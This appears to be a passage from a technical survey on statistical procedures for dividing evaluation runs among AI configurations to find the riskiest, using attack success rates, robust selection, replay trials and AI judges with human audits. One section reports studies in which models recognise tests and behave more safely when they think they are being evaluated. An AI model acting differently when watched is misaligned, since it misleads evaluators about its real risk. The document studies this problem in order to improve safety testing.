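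In the test with 25 candidates, MO-SCORE had a slightly lower error than MOCBA at budgets of up to 2,000 runs. At much larger budgets, MOCBA eventually did worse than dividing the runs evenly among the candidates. Applegate and colleagues think this happened because both of MOCBA's error bounds had become too small for the computer to distinguish from zero, so it defaulted to reducing only exclusion errors. By then, its actual error was already close to zero.

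A more basic difficulty is that the Pareto set grows with the number of scores. Among 50 randomly generated candidates, the Pareto set had a median of 21 members with four scores and 30 with five. With five scores, even a perfect selection would therefore leave the developer with most of the candidates. Some theoretical work, such as *Optimal Multi-Objective Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Chen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025), instead covers how to find the best candidate on each score separately. In the example, this would identify E as the safest and B as the most capable but miss D, the compromise.

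### Combining the scores into one

The developer can avoid most of these difficulties by combining the two rates into a single value:

capability − λ × risk.

The weight λ is the amount of capability that the developer would give up to reduce risk by one unit. Weighting risk by λ combines the two scores from each run into one number, so the single-score procedures apply. For these five configurations, B has the highest value if λ is below about 0.77, D if λ is between 0.77 and 7.5, and E if λ is above 7.5.

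A combined value can hide large differences in risk. With λ = 1, C and E both have a value of 0.45, although attacks on C succeed twice as often as attacks on E. A combined value also lets high capability make up for any amount of risk, so a developer with an absolute limit on risk has to apply that limit separately.

*Multi-Objective Simulation Optimization on Finite Sets* (Feldman, Hunter and Pasupathy, 2015) uses many weights instead of one and forms the Pareto set from every candidate that wins under at least one. Trying many values of λ in the simple formula above can miss part of the set. For example, a configuration with a risk of 0.20 and a capability of 0.75 would belong to the developer's Pareto set, but for any λ, either B or D would have a higher value.

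Instead of using a weighted sum, the experimenter can supply a function that names the preferred candidate for any set of true means. Yoon and Bekker describe procedures from the 1980s that use such a function and guarantee a chosen PCS if the true means are far enough from any point where the preference would change. They found no later work on this approach, and suggest that this is because it does not use the Pareto set.

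A single weight is enough if the developer can justify it before testing and would choose the same configuration for any other reasonable weight. If the reasonable range is from 2 to 5, the developer would choose D at every weight and does not need to identify the full Pareto set. If the range is from 0.5 to 1, the choice between B and D depends on the weight, and more runs cannot settle what the weight should be.

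## What if the test items do not represent real use?

So far, a candidate's true mean has been its average over an endless series of tests. But the average that matters is over the requests it will receive after release, and the developer has only a limited sample of those. Simulation researchers face the same problem when they model a hospital from a few dozen recorded operations. They call the distribution of outside conditions the input distribution, and the error from knowing it imperfectly input uncertainty. *Data-Driven Optimal Computing Budget Allocation Under Input Uncertainty* (Wang and Zhou, 2023) distinguishes input uncertainty from the randomness of the simulation itself. More runs reduce that randomness, but only more real-world data reduce input uncertainty.

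### More items or more repeats

Suppose the developer collects a random sample of N real attacks and tries each one r times on both A and B. With unlimited repeats of one attack, it would learn A's exact lead over B on that attack. Some tricks work mainly against A and others mainly against B, so this lead varies. Let it average 0.05 over all real attacks, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and let run-to-run randomness add a variance of 0.20 to the difference between two single scores. The squared standard error of A's observed lead is then

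(0.3² + 0.20/r)/N.

| Attacks | Repeats of each | Runs per configuration | Standard error | Chance that B outscores A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.054 | 18% |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 0.036 | 8% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 0.032 | 6% |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.030 | 5% |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.024 | 2% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.012 | below 0.01% |

Repeats shrink only the second term, so 100 attacks leave a standard error of 0.3/√100 = 0.03 however often the developer repeats them. A's true lead is 0.05, so about one in twenty samples of 100 attacks puts B ahead. With such a sample, more repeats only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

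But new attacks may cost much more than runs. If an attack costs $50 to collect and check and a run costs $2, the cheapest way to compare A and B with a given accuracy is to use each attack about five times. Two repeats of each attack are enough to estimate both sources of error. The developer estimates the run-to-run variance from the differences between repeats, then subtracts half of it from the variance of the attacks' average leads. If the run-to-run variance is 0.20 and the variance of the average leads is 0.19, the remainder is 0.09, or 0.3².

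An evaluator who ignores the variation between attacks will report a confidence interval that is far too narrow. With 100 attacks repeated 20 times, the 95% interval for a lead of 0.05 would appear to be 0.03 to 0.07, when the correct interval is −0.01 to 0.11. *Input-output uncertainty comparisons for optimization via simulation* (2016) provides joint intervals for the difference between each candidate and the best of the others, accounting for both kinds of error.

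### Guarantees that no number of runs can meet

A procedure with a PCS of 95% is 95% likely to name the configuration that is riskiest on the collected attacks. Song, Nelson and Hong (2015), in *Input Uncertainty and Indifference-Zone Ranking & Selection*, point out that a different candidate may be the best (here, the riskiest) in reality. They split the effect of an imperfect sample into a part that all candidates share and a part that differs between them. The shared part cancels when candidates are compared, but the differing part remains, and the developer cannot tell from the averages how much of a candidate's lead is due to it. Song and colleagues therefore consider the PCS averaged over all the samples that might have been collected.

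In their model, even with this average and unlimited runs, the smallest lead detectable with the required PCS is h·s, where s is the remaining standard error and h is the constant from Bechhofer's formula. With s = 0.03 and a PCS of 95%, this lead is about 0.049 for two configurations and 0.065 for five.

An indifference zone of 0.05 is therefore barely feasible for A and B alone, requiring about 8,300 runs each, compared with about 220 without input uncertainty. With five configurations it is impossible, because the average PCS cannot exceed about 86% if all four rivals trail by exactly 0.05. The developer then has to widen the zone, accept a lower PCS or collect at least about 170 attacks. The 0.03 figure already assumes that all configurations face the same attacks. Song and colleagues show that sharing the remaining randomness as well would reduce the number of runs but not the smallest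 detectable lead.

This limit matters less when the true gaps are large. D and E trail A by at least six times 0.03, so 100 attacks are plenty to rule them out. Elimination procedures such as Kim–Nelson exploit large gaps, but a misleading sample can cause them to drop A, and further runs make that more likely. Song and colleagues adjust the elimination limits to allow for this. But if the input uncertainty is too large, the adjusted limits move apart instead of closing as testing continues, and the method fails.

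### When the mix of attacks is wrong

Many test sets are not random samples of real use. Suppose half of the developer's test items are plain requests, 30% are role-play and 20% are requests in code. The overall rates are the same as before.

| Configuration | Plain | Role-play | Coded | Test mix | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
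| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

If the share of coded requests rises and the other two types keep their five-to-three ratio, A's rate stays at 0.30 while B's rises. B is the riskiest once coded requests make up more than 30% of real attacks, which even a million runs on the test mix would not reveal.

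If the developer knows the real shares, it can reweight the items. With a real share of 40%, each coded item counts double and every other item counts three quarters, which gives B a rate of 0.35. Fixing the number of attacks of each type, instead of leaving it to chance, also reduces the remaining standard error, in the example from 0.03 to about 0.02 for 100 attacks. *Extreme Population Selection under Multistage Sampling design With Applications* (Shivam, Chattopadhyay and Hazra, 2026) builds such weights into sequential procedures for finding the best or worst of several populations. However, reweighting cannot correct for a type of attack that is missing from the test.

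### Judging each candidate by its worst scenario

A developer that does not know the real shares can list several plausible input distributions and judge each candidate by the one that gives it the worst result. Fan, Hong and Zhang (2019) take this approach in *Distributionally Robust Selection of the Best*. In their simulations, they list the standard types of distribution that a statistical test does not reject on the available data. They regard averaging over the distributions as equally important and suggest that decision-makers consider both.

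They treat lower scores as better, so they look for the candidate whose highest mean across scenarios is lowest. With risk scores and the three attack types as scenarios, this rule finds the safest configuration, which is useful for choosing what to release. Here it selects E, whose rate is at most 0.15 for every attack type.

A team that fears an overlooked danger wants the configuration with the highest attack success rate in any scenario, which is B. With ordinary procedures, reversing the sign of the scores is enough to find the riskiest candidate, but here it would select C, the configuration whose lowest rate is highest. Attacks on C succeed 20% of the time even in its mildest scenario, but A and B are far more dangerous in their worst scenarios.

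For that purpose, the developer can treat each of the 15 pairs of configuration and scenario as a candidate, run an ordinary procedure and name the configuration in the winning pair. Confusing two scenarios of the same configuration does not change which configuration is named, so an error can arise only from the 12 comparisons between B's rate on coded requests and the other configurations' rates. By Bonferroni's inequality, about 350 runs per pair, or 5,200 in total, give a PCS of 95% if the highest rate exceeds every rate of the other configurations by at least 0.10. The same guarantee for a single mix of attacks takes about 1,170 runs.

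### Which pairs need most of the runs

With k candidates and m scenarios there are k × m pairs, but the search for the safest configuration depends on only a few. To show that E is the safest, the developer must check that all three of E's rates are low and find one scenario for each other configuration where its rate is higher. That makes k + m − 1 critical pairs, or 7 of the 15. The search for the highest minimum, whose answer is C, has the same structure. The search for the highest rate in any scenario has (k − 1)m + 1 critical pairs, or 13 of the 15, because one pair is enough to show that B is dangerous, but every rate of every other configuration has to be lower. The savings described below therefore apply to the first two searches.

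Fan and colleagues use the smaller count in a two-stage procedure that resembles Clark and Yang's. Every pair gets 4t²S²/δ² runs in total, where S² is again the largest first-stage variance of a difference, and t now allows for an error of α/(k + m − 2) per comparison. The procedure then selects the candidate whose highest average is lowest.

The factor of 4 comes from dividing the tolerance δ equally between finding each candidate's worst scenario and comparing the candidates. Allowing for all km − 1 comparisons instead of k + m − 2 would have taken about 50% to 90% more runs in the tests. A sequential version drops single scenarios and whole candidates as testing proceeds. It has to allow for all km − 1 comparisons, because it might drop a candidate's true worst scenario early, but it still needed far fewer runs. Both versions selected correctly every time in these tests, against a target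 of 95%, so they are conservative.

*Optimal Computing Budget Allocation with Input Uncertainty* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2016) extends OCBA to the same problem for a fixed budget, giving a robust OCBA. The sum of n²/σ² over all scenarios of the selected candidate should equal the sum over the worst scenarios of the others, where n is the number of runs for a candidate-scenario pair and σ² is its variance. With only one scenario, this is OCBA's square-root formula. In a test with ten candidates, ten scenarios and about 7,700 runs, the even split had a PCS of 0.88, an indifference-zone procedure with the same average number of runs reached 0.99, and robust OCBA made no errors in 3,000 repetitions.

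These allocations assume that the critical pairs are known, but a real procedure has to find them. *Sequential Additivity in Distributionally Robust Ranking and Selection* (Li, Wan and Hong, 2025) studies a simple rule for doing so. In each round, the rule identifies each candidate's worst scenario so far and picks as leader the candidate whose worst scenario is least bad. It then runs each of the leader's scenarios once, and runs every other candidate once on its worst scenario so far.

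They prove that the error falls exponentially and that, with k candidates and m scenarios, exactly k + m − 1 candidate-scenario pairs keep receiving runs as the budget grows without limit. Any procedure whose probability of correct selection (PCS) approaches 1 needs at least that many. With ten candidates and five scenarios, 14 of the 50 pairs received nearly all the runs. These pairs did not always include a rejected candidate's true worst scenario, because a candidate can be rejected on any scenario where it does worse than the leader does in the leader's own worst scenario.

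Li and colleagues found that sharing randomness between candidates in the same scenario raised PCS, while sharing it between scenarios of the same candidate lowered PCS. In the second case, one lucky draw can make a candidate look safe in all its scenarios. A developer who rewrites the same forbidden requests as plain, role-play and coded attacks may create this problem.

### Is the list of scenarios good enough?

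A worst-case selection depends on which scenarios the developer lists. Suppose the scenarios are mixes with different shares of coded requests. If the largest share is 25%, B's highest rate is 0.275 and the developer names A as riskiest, but if it is 40%, B's highest rate is 0.35 and the developer names B. Leaving out a real danger makes the result too optimistic, while including a far-fetched scenario can let that scenario decide the selection.

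Fan and colleagues' main test doesn't address this objection, because the true type of distribution was always among the candidates. They used a sample of service times to choose the number of servers for a queue. The test does show that relying on one scenario, here the best-fitting distribution, can be worse than the robust approach. With 50 observations, the best-fitting distribution was of the wrong type about 17% of the time. When service times varied most, decisions based on the wrong type cost 31% more than the robust ones. With 500 observations, the two approaches did about equally well.

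They also scheduled four caesarean sections using records from a Chinese hospital. They treated the full records as the true distribution, so the list of fitted distributions might not have included an exact match. The robust schedule still had a lower average cost than three alternatives. This suggests that an approximately correct list can be good enough, but it is little evidence about attacks that nobody thought of.

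A worst-case approach is easier to justify for deliberate misuse than for queues. Attackers choose the attacks that work, so if coded requests succeed against B 65% of the time, their share will probably rise. An all-coded scenario may then be more realistic than the past mix.

### Updating the mix during testing

Real-world data may also arrive during testing. Wang and Zhou treat real use as a mixture of components, such as the three attack types, with unknown weights. When new data arrive, they update the weights and estimate each candidate's mean as the weighted sum of its averages on the components. Earlier runs remain useful because changing the weights does not affect a candidate's average on any component. They assign the next runs to the pairs of candidate and component that reduce the error fastest under the current weights.

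For a single candidate, the weighted sum is most accurate if each component gets runs in proportion to its weight times the standard deviation of its scores. In the original mix, coded requests make up 20% of real attacks and should get 25% of B's runs. If new data raise their share of real attacks to 40%, they should get 47% of the runs.

The new data also reduce an error that more test runs cannot. If the developer estimates the shares from 100 real attacks, uncertainty about the shares alone gives A's lead over B a standard error of about 0.023, which falls to 0.007 with 1,000 attacks. Wang and Zhou prove that their procedures eventually select correctly and approach the best division of runs, and they extend the procedures to components that must be estimated from the data. But these results require the true mix to stay fixed, which is doubtful when attackers adapt. Also, before release,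 the only records of real use come from earlier models.

### When the model recognises the test

All these remedies depend on a model responding to a request in a test as it would in real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use much better than chance, but not as well as people could. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that awareness of being tested made models less likely to act covertly.

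Suppose A recognises a fraction q of the attacks as tests and resists all of those, while B recognises none. A's expected rate in testing is 0.30 × (1 − q), which is below B's 0.25 once q exceeds one sixth. More runs then make the developer more confident, wrongly, that B is the riskiest. New items, better weights and a longer list of scenarios do not help if A still recognises the same fraction of attacks as tests. If every configuration recognised the same fraction, all the rates would fall in proportion and the ranking would stay the same, but the gaps would be smaller and harder to detect.

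The developer has to make the tests harder to recognise, or compare the results with behaviour in real use. If it can put an upper limit on q for each configuration, it can at least check whether recognition could have changed the ranking. For example, if the observed rate is 0.24, q is at most 0.2, and the model resists every attack it recognises as a test, the true rate is at most 0.30. The problem is more serious when the developer uses the same scores to choose the safest configuration for release, because the choice favours configurations that are good at recognising tests.

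## How have these procedures performed in evaluations of language models?

Most trials of selection procedures on language models replay stored results. Researchers start with a table of every candidate's score on every test item, let a procedure uncover a few entries at a time, and record how soon it identifies the candidate with the highest average in the whole table. They can repeat this hundreds of times without running the models again. All the trials described here look for the best-performing models or prompts, so applying their results to the search for the riskiest candidate requires some care.

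### Early trials on models and prompts

In 2024, comparing 153 models on all 805 AlpacaEval instructions would have cost almost $800. In *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024) tried to find the best model for less with UCB-E, whose setting *a* controls how much it explores. They replayed six tables with 103 to 205 candidates and 784 to 1,546 items each. In four tables the candidates were models, some with several sampling settings, and in two they were different prompts for one model.

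On AlpacaEval without GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the judge, UCB-E needed 8% of the table to find the best model, or one counted as equally good, in all 50 repetitions. That is about 9,850 runs, or 64 per model. Methods that chose entries at random needed 80% to 90% of the table. The share needed rose from just under 5% on the easiest table to over 20% on the hardest. The prompt tables were the hardest, probably because prompts for the same model give similar results.

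Zhou and colleagues also tested a variant that predicts the missing scores. It treats each score as roughly the product of one number for the candidate and one for the item. It fits these numbers to the known scores 64 times, with slightly different data each time, and then tests the item on which the 64 predictions differ most. On the hard prompt tables, this variant left about another 10% of the table untested. On the easy ones, plain UCB-E was better by 2% to 3%.

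These results have little theoretical support. For all six tables, the bound on UCB-E's error probability is above 1, and therefore uninformative, even if the budget covers every entry. Zhou and colleagues set the exploration parameter *a* to 1 because that value worked best on the same tables, and a new evaluator could not choose it that way.

The savings also depend on having many weak candidates. If the developer of configurations A to E used UCB-E with *a* = 1 for 1,000 runs and every configuration performed exactly as expected, A would get about 770 runs, B 135, C 54, and D and E about 20 each. Fixing this allocation in advance would give a summed error of about 0.16, slightly worse than the 0.14 of an even split, because B gets too few runs.

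*Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (2024) used elimination procedures, under the name TRIPLE, to choose among prompts. One version uses Sequential Halving. With 32 prompts and 320 runs, it gives each prompt only 2 runs in the first round, so bad luck can easily eliminate a good prompt.

### Using predicted scores without trusting them

Predicted scores can make the wrong candidate win if they are too high for one candidate and too low for another. Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano developed a procedure called PULSE that corrects for these errors (*Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, 2026).

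Suppose a test has 1,000 attacks. A has faced 100 of them, and 30 succeeded. The prediction model predicts 315 successes among the other 900, which would give A a rate of 0.345. PULSE now runs A on 50 attacks drawn at random from those 900. The predictions for these 50 add up to 17.5 successes, but only 15 attacks succeed. The predictions were therefore too high by 2.5 in 50, which scales to 45 in 900, and the corrected estimate is (30 + 315 − 45)/1,000 = 0.30.

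Because PULSE draws the new attacks at random, the correction is right on average even if the predictions are poor. PULSE averages these estimates over a candidate's batches and otherwise chooses candidates as UCB-E does. It multiplies the predictions by a weight between 0 and 1. This weight should be lower when the predictions are uninformative. With the best weight, the variance of an estimate is at most 1 − ρ² times what it would be without predictions, where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual scores. A correlation of 0.7 cuts the variance by about half.

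Tolochinsky and colleagues used results for 4,400 models on six benchmarks with 21,500 questions. They learned the characteristics of the questions from the older half of the models and searched for the best model in the newer half. In their main comparison, they formed groups of 1,000 strong models in which the best model led the second-best by about 1, 2 or 3 percentage points. They allowed each method up to 540,800 runs and repeated each test 500 times.

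PULSE identified the best model in 95% of repetitions with up to 46% fewer runs than UCB-E. A method that treated the predictions as real scores did worst on both sets of questions, at every gap and budget. The correction therefore matters more than the predictions. But Tolochinsky and colleagues chose groups with a clear leader, so this comparison leaves out the smallest gaps between top models. Kotawala's results for MMLU-Pro suggest that leading models are often closer than that.

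### Saving human grading

When people grade the answers, their time may cost more than the runs. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, replayed 37 evaluations from WMT, an annual machine translation competition. The evaluations contained about 290,000 human scores in total and averaged 15 systems and 570 items each. They aimed to rank the systems correctly, with mistakes near the top counting most. In the table, 1 means a perfect ranking, and each figure is an average over different budgets.

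| Rule for choosing the next system | Items in random order | Hard items first, allowing for grading time |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.924 | 0.942 |
| Successive Rejects | 0.949 | 0.956 |
| At random, in proportion to 1/rank | 0.951 | 0.962 |
| Greedy choice by someone who sees all the scores | 0.951 | 0.964 |

Under the 1/rank rule, the current leader is twice as likely to get the next run as the system in second place. With items in random order, this rule reduces the weighted share of wrongly ordered pairs from about 3.8% to 2.5% and does as well as a greedy rule that uses the true answers.

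The right-hand column uses estimates that adjust for the difficulty of each item. Without this adjustment, the order of the items can make an adaptive procedure do worse than an even split. In Zouhar and colleagues' comparison of plain averages with easy items first, Successive Rejects scored 0.749 and the even split scored 0.873. Systems that dropped out early had been tested only on easy items, so their averages were too high. Adjusting for difficulty raised the score of Successive Rejects to 0.912.

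Zouhar and colleagues report that the 2026 competition used adaptive allocation with live graders. As weak systems drop out, graders see better translations and may become stricter, a problem that a replay can't reproduce. Graders of attack results could also change their standards as a procedure concentrates on the most dangerous configurations.

*Which LLM to pick?* (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) considers prompts that arrive one at a time. Every candidate model answers every prompt, and the paper's procedure, Online LLM Picker, chooses whether to request a reference answer for judging the candidates' answers. It is more likely to request one when the answers differ widely and it is still unclear which candidate is best. It weights each result by 1 divided by the probability of the request, so that prompts unlikely to trigger a request still count in full on average.

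The trial covered ten datasets and more than 130 models. Online LLM Picker needed up to 71.67% fewer reference answers than the best alternative to identify the best model. To find a model within 0.1% of the best score, it needed between 0.67% and 70.69% fewer. When a model within 2.5% was good enough, it needed no fewer on three datasets, and 20% and 28% more on two others.

This approach does not reduce the number of runs. Turrin and colleagues also scored answers by their similarity to the reference text, which is a poor guide to harm because dangerous instructions and a version with one crucial error may be almost identical as text.

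### When some candidates cost more to run

The GittinsEval procedure of Xie and colleagues accounts for differences in the price of running each candidate. For each one, it calculates how good the best alternative would have to be for further runs of the candidate to stop being worthwhile. This value is higher if the candidate looks promising, its score is uncertain or its runs are cheap. The candidate with the highest value gets the next batch, and testing stops when that candidate has already been tested on every item.

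Tests of GittinsEval replayed three of the tables from Zhou and colleagues, with 103 to 152 candidates each. They also used 57 subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, with 1,500 combinations of model and prompt per subject. No method could spend more than 10% of the cost of a full evaluation. GittinsEval often came very close to the best candidate's score after spending 1% to 2% of that full cost, and its stopping rule usually ended testing at between 1% and 10%. On subjects with few questions, two methods from Bayesian optimisation sometimes chose better candidates than GittinsEval.

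To use the stopping rule, evaluators must put a value on mistakes, as in the "economics of selection". When all runs cost the same, Xie and colleagues treated one percentage point of accuracy as worth 100 runs, a value they chose after trying others on the same benchmarks. Placing a much higher value on each percentage point of overlooked risk would make testing last longer.

### Cheap AI judges and a few human audits

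Many evaluators let another language model grade the answers. This is cheap, but the judge may make different mistakes on different candidates. In an invented example, a judge recognises 90% of the successful attacks on both A and B. It also wrongly flags 2% of the failed attacks on A and 12% of those on B, perhaps because B's harmless answers are long and sound cooperative. For 1,000 attacks on each, the expected results are:

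| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 300 | 250 |
| Successful attacks that the judge flags | 270 | 225 |
| Failed attacks that the judge flags | 14 | 90 |
| Total flagged | 284 | 315 |

More runs would only make the developer more certain that B is riskier. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that no procedure can avoid this problem with judge scores alone. If there is no limit on how much the judge's bias can differ between candidates, two situations can produce the same judge scores but have different best candidates. Any procedure must then be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

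Real judges make enough mistakes for this to matter. *SciIntBench* (2026) measures whether models go along with breaches of research integrity. In a check of 1,000 answers, two AI judges agreed with the majority of three human graders on 90.8% and 91.5% of the answers that could be compared. Agreement was lowest for covert requests, where the human graders also disagreed most with each other. The two judges agreed with each other on 96.3% of the full set of answers, but a second judge can't replace a human check if it makes many of the same mistakes as the first.

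People can check some of the answers, but choosing which ones to check creates another bias. Suppose the developer audits each flagged answer from A with probability 0.5 and each unflagged one with probability 0.1. About 138 of the roughly 214 audits will find a successful attack. Because most of the audits go to flagged answers, a plain average of the audited answers would put A's rate at 0.65 instead of 0.30, and more audits under the same rule would not correct this.

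Ao and colleagues correct this by weighting each audited answer by 1 divided by its probability of an audit:

estimated rate = average of F + average of (audited/π) × (Y − F),

where F is the judge's score, Y is the human's, π is the probability of an audit, and "audited" is 1 if the audit took place and 0 if it did not. For A, the audits will find about 7 of the 14 false flags, each counting as −2, and about 3 of the 30 missed successes, each counting as +10. The correction is therefore (30 − 14)/1,000, which raises the judge's 0.284 to the true 0.30. For B, it lowers 0.315 to 0.25.

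Every answer must have some chance of being audited, because if the developer checked only flagged answers, it would never learn how many successful attacks the judge misses. The corrected estimates are noisy, however, because each missed success that an audit finds counts ten times.

At these audit rates, reducing the chance of confusing A and B to 5% takes about 1,080 runs per configuration, and people check about 240 of them. If people graded every run, about 430 would be enough. Using the judge saves nearly half the human work but requires two and a half times as many runs. Ao and colleagues give $0.01 for a judged run and $0.20 for an audit as typical prices. At those prices, the judge lowers the cost per configuration from about $90 to $58. If a run costs $2, the judge more than doubles the cost, and the developer should have people grade every answer.

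Ao and colleagues also give confidence intervals that remain valid whenever testing stops and however the procedure chooses its audits, as long as every answer has at least a fixed minimum probability of being audited. But with five configurations, a minimum audit probability of 0.1 and a 5% error, separating A from B with these intervals would take about five million runs each. A developer would have to accept an approximate guarantee or use methods with tighter intervals.

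*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested another such method with deliberately poor judges. Some were biased, some made strongly correlated errors, and others all failed on the same 8% of items. The results stayed valid because the method relies on randomised audits for validity, not on the judges' accuracy. Poor judges only increased the number of human labels needed.

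A single audit can sometimes be used for several candidates, because once a person determines the correct answer to a question, that answer can be used to score every candidate's response. Ao and colleagues prove that sharing audits this way can reduce the auditing needed for selection, as can looking at the judge's scores before deciding whether to audit. They report that their procedures needed substantially less human review on simulated and customer-service data. Sharing would work for attacks with a checkable result, but not if a person has to judge separately whether each answer contains usable instructions.

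There is no standard share of answers that people should check. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) notes that evaluators have very little guidance on this and gives a way to calculate how many human and AI ratings to collect, based on how well one predicts the other. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) requires a set of human-labelled answers to correct the AI judge's bias. It finds that corrected judge scores can be more precise than human grading alone, but only when the judge is accurate enough.

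### What a replay can show

A replay is good evidence that one procedure finds the winner of a table sooner than another, but the table's winner may not be the better model. Suppose two models answer about 65% of questions correctly, one is truly better by 1 percentage point, and their results have a correlation of 0.5. On a table of 1,000 questions, the weaker model comes out ahead about 25% of the time, so a procedure that always finds the table's winner would pick the wrong model that often.

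Zhou and colleagues allow for this by also accepting candidates that are within 0.1 or 1 percentage point of the winner, or that a statistical test can't distinguish from it. Under the statistical criterion, a smaller table makes candidates harder to distinguish, so more of them count as correct.

Replays also make estimates look more precise than they would be in open-ended testing. Once a procedure has used half of a table's items, the squared standard error of its estimate of the table average is half what it would be if the supply of items were endless. Once it has used all of them, the error is zero. This is appropriate if the benchmark itself is the target, as it is for PULSE, but not if the items represent the attacks that a model will face in use.

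Savings measured as a share of the table are hard to transfer from one evaluation to another. On AlpacaEval, 8% of the table was enough partly because most of the 153 models scored far below the best. With five configurations and 1,000 attacks, 5% of the table is 50 attacks per configuration, and B would outscore A about 29% of the time if they faced separate sets of attacks.

The trials are also not fully independent. Xie and colleagues used tables from Zhou and colleagues, and most teams tested their own procedure. SySRs, for example, did less well in an outside test. The largest reported savings are the best results among several datasets.

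### From the most capable candidate to the riskiest

A laboratory with stored attack results for many configurations could replay them in the same way, counting the most vulnerable configuration as the winner. Dropping clear losers, using the same test items for every configuration and correcting predicted scores should also help there if attack success rates resemble the accuracy rates in the published tables.

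Many attack success rates are much lower, and several procedures would then need new settings. With *a* = 1, UCB-E would hardly distinguish between rates of 0.02 and 0.01, giving the riskier candidate only about 123 runs for every 100 on the other. GittinsEval assumes a variance of 0.25 for each score, which is about 25 times too high at a success rate of 0.01. It also subtracts one standard deviation from each candidate's estimated score when making its final choice. This is sensible for choosing a model to use, but it might cause a safety team to overlook a dangerous configuration that has had few runs.

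Predictions also help less when successes are rare. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and a prediction model correctly narrows the successes down to a tenth of the attacks, each with a 10% chance of success. Using these predictions reduces the variance of PULSE's estimate by only about 9%.

A judge's false alarms can swamp rare successes. If 20 of 10,000 attacks succeed and the judge catches 90% of successes but wrongly flags 1% of failures, it will flag about 118 answers, of which only 18 are real. The apparent ranking of candidates would then depend mainly on how often the judge raises a false alarm for each. Checking all 118 by hand is cheap, but the two missed successes are hidden among nearly 9,900 unflagged answers. (For rare behaviour, the forecasts by Jones and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by estimating each query's probability.)

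A stored table also cannot represent a tester who adapts to the model's answers, because each attack depends on what happened before and may not be in the table. A skilled tester may find a weakness in one configuration only because they spent longer on it. An adaptive procedure that gives a configuration more attempts would then also raise its measured risk.

Tests with long agentic runs allow too few runs for much adaptation. Tolochinsky and colleagues cite costs of up to $2,829 to evaluate one agent once on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, and about $40,000 to compare nine models on nine benchmarks. PULSE starts with a batch of 64 runs per candidate, more than many agentic tests can include in total. In the AISI test described earlier, each of the two models had ten attempts at the simulated network attack. A procedure could still stop testing a clearly weaker model after a few attempts,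 but it would have little data for deciding how to divide the rest.

None of these trials selected a candidate by risk, and none shows how an AI laboratory or a government institute divides its safety-testing runs among candidates. Such trials or rules may still exist, since evaluators do not have to publish them. AISI's equal numbers of attempts in one published comparison are consistent with an even split, but they do not establish its general practice. The case for adaptive allocation in safety testing therefore rests on theory, simulations and trials of capability, and a team that wants to use it should first test it by replaying its own past attack results.
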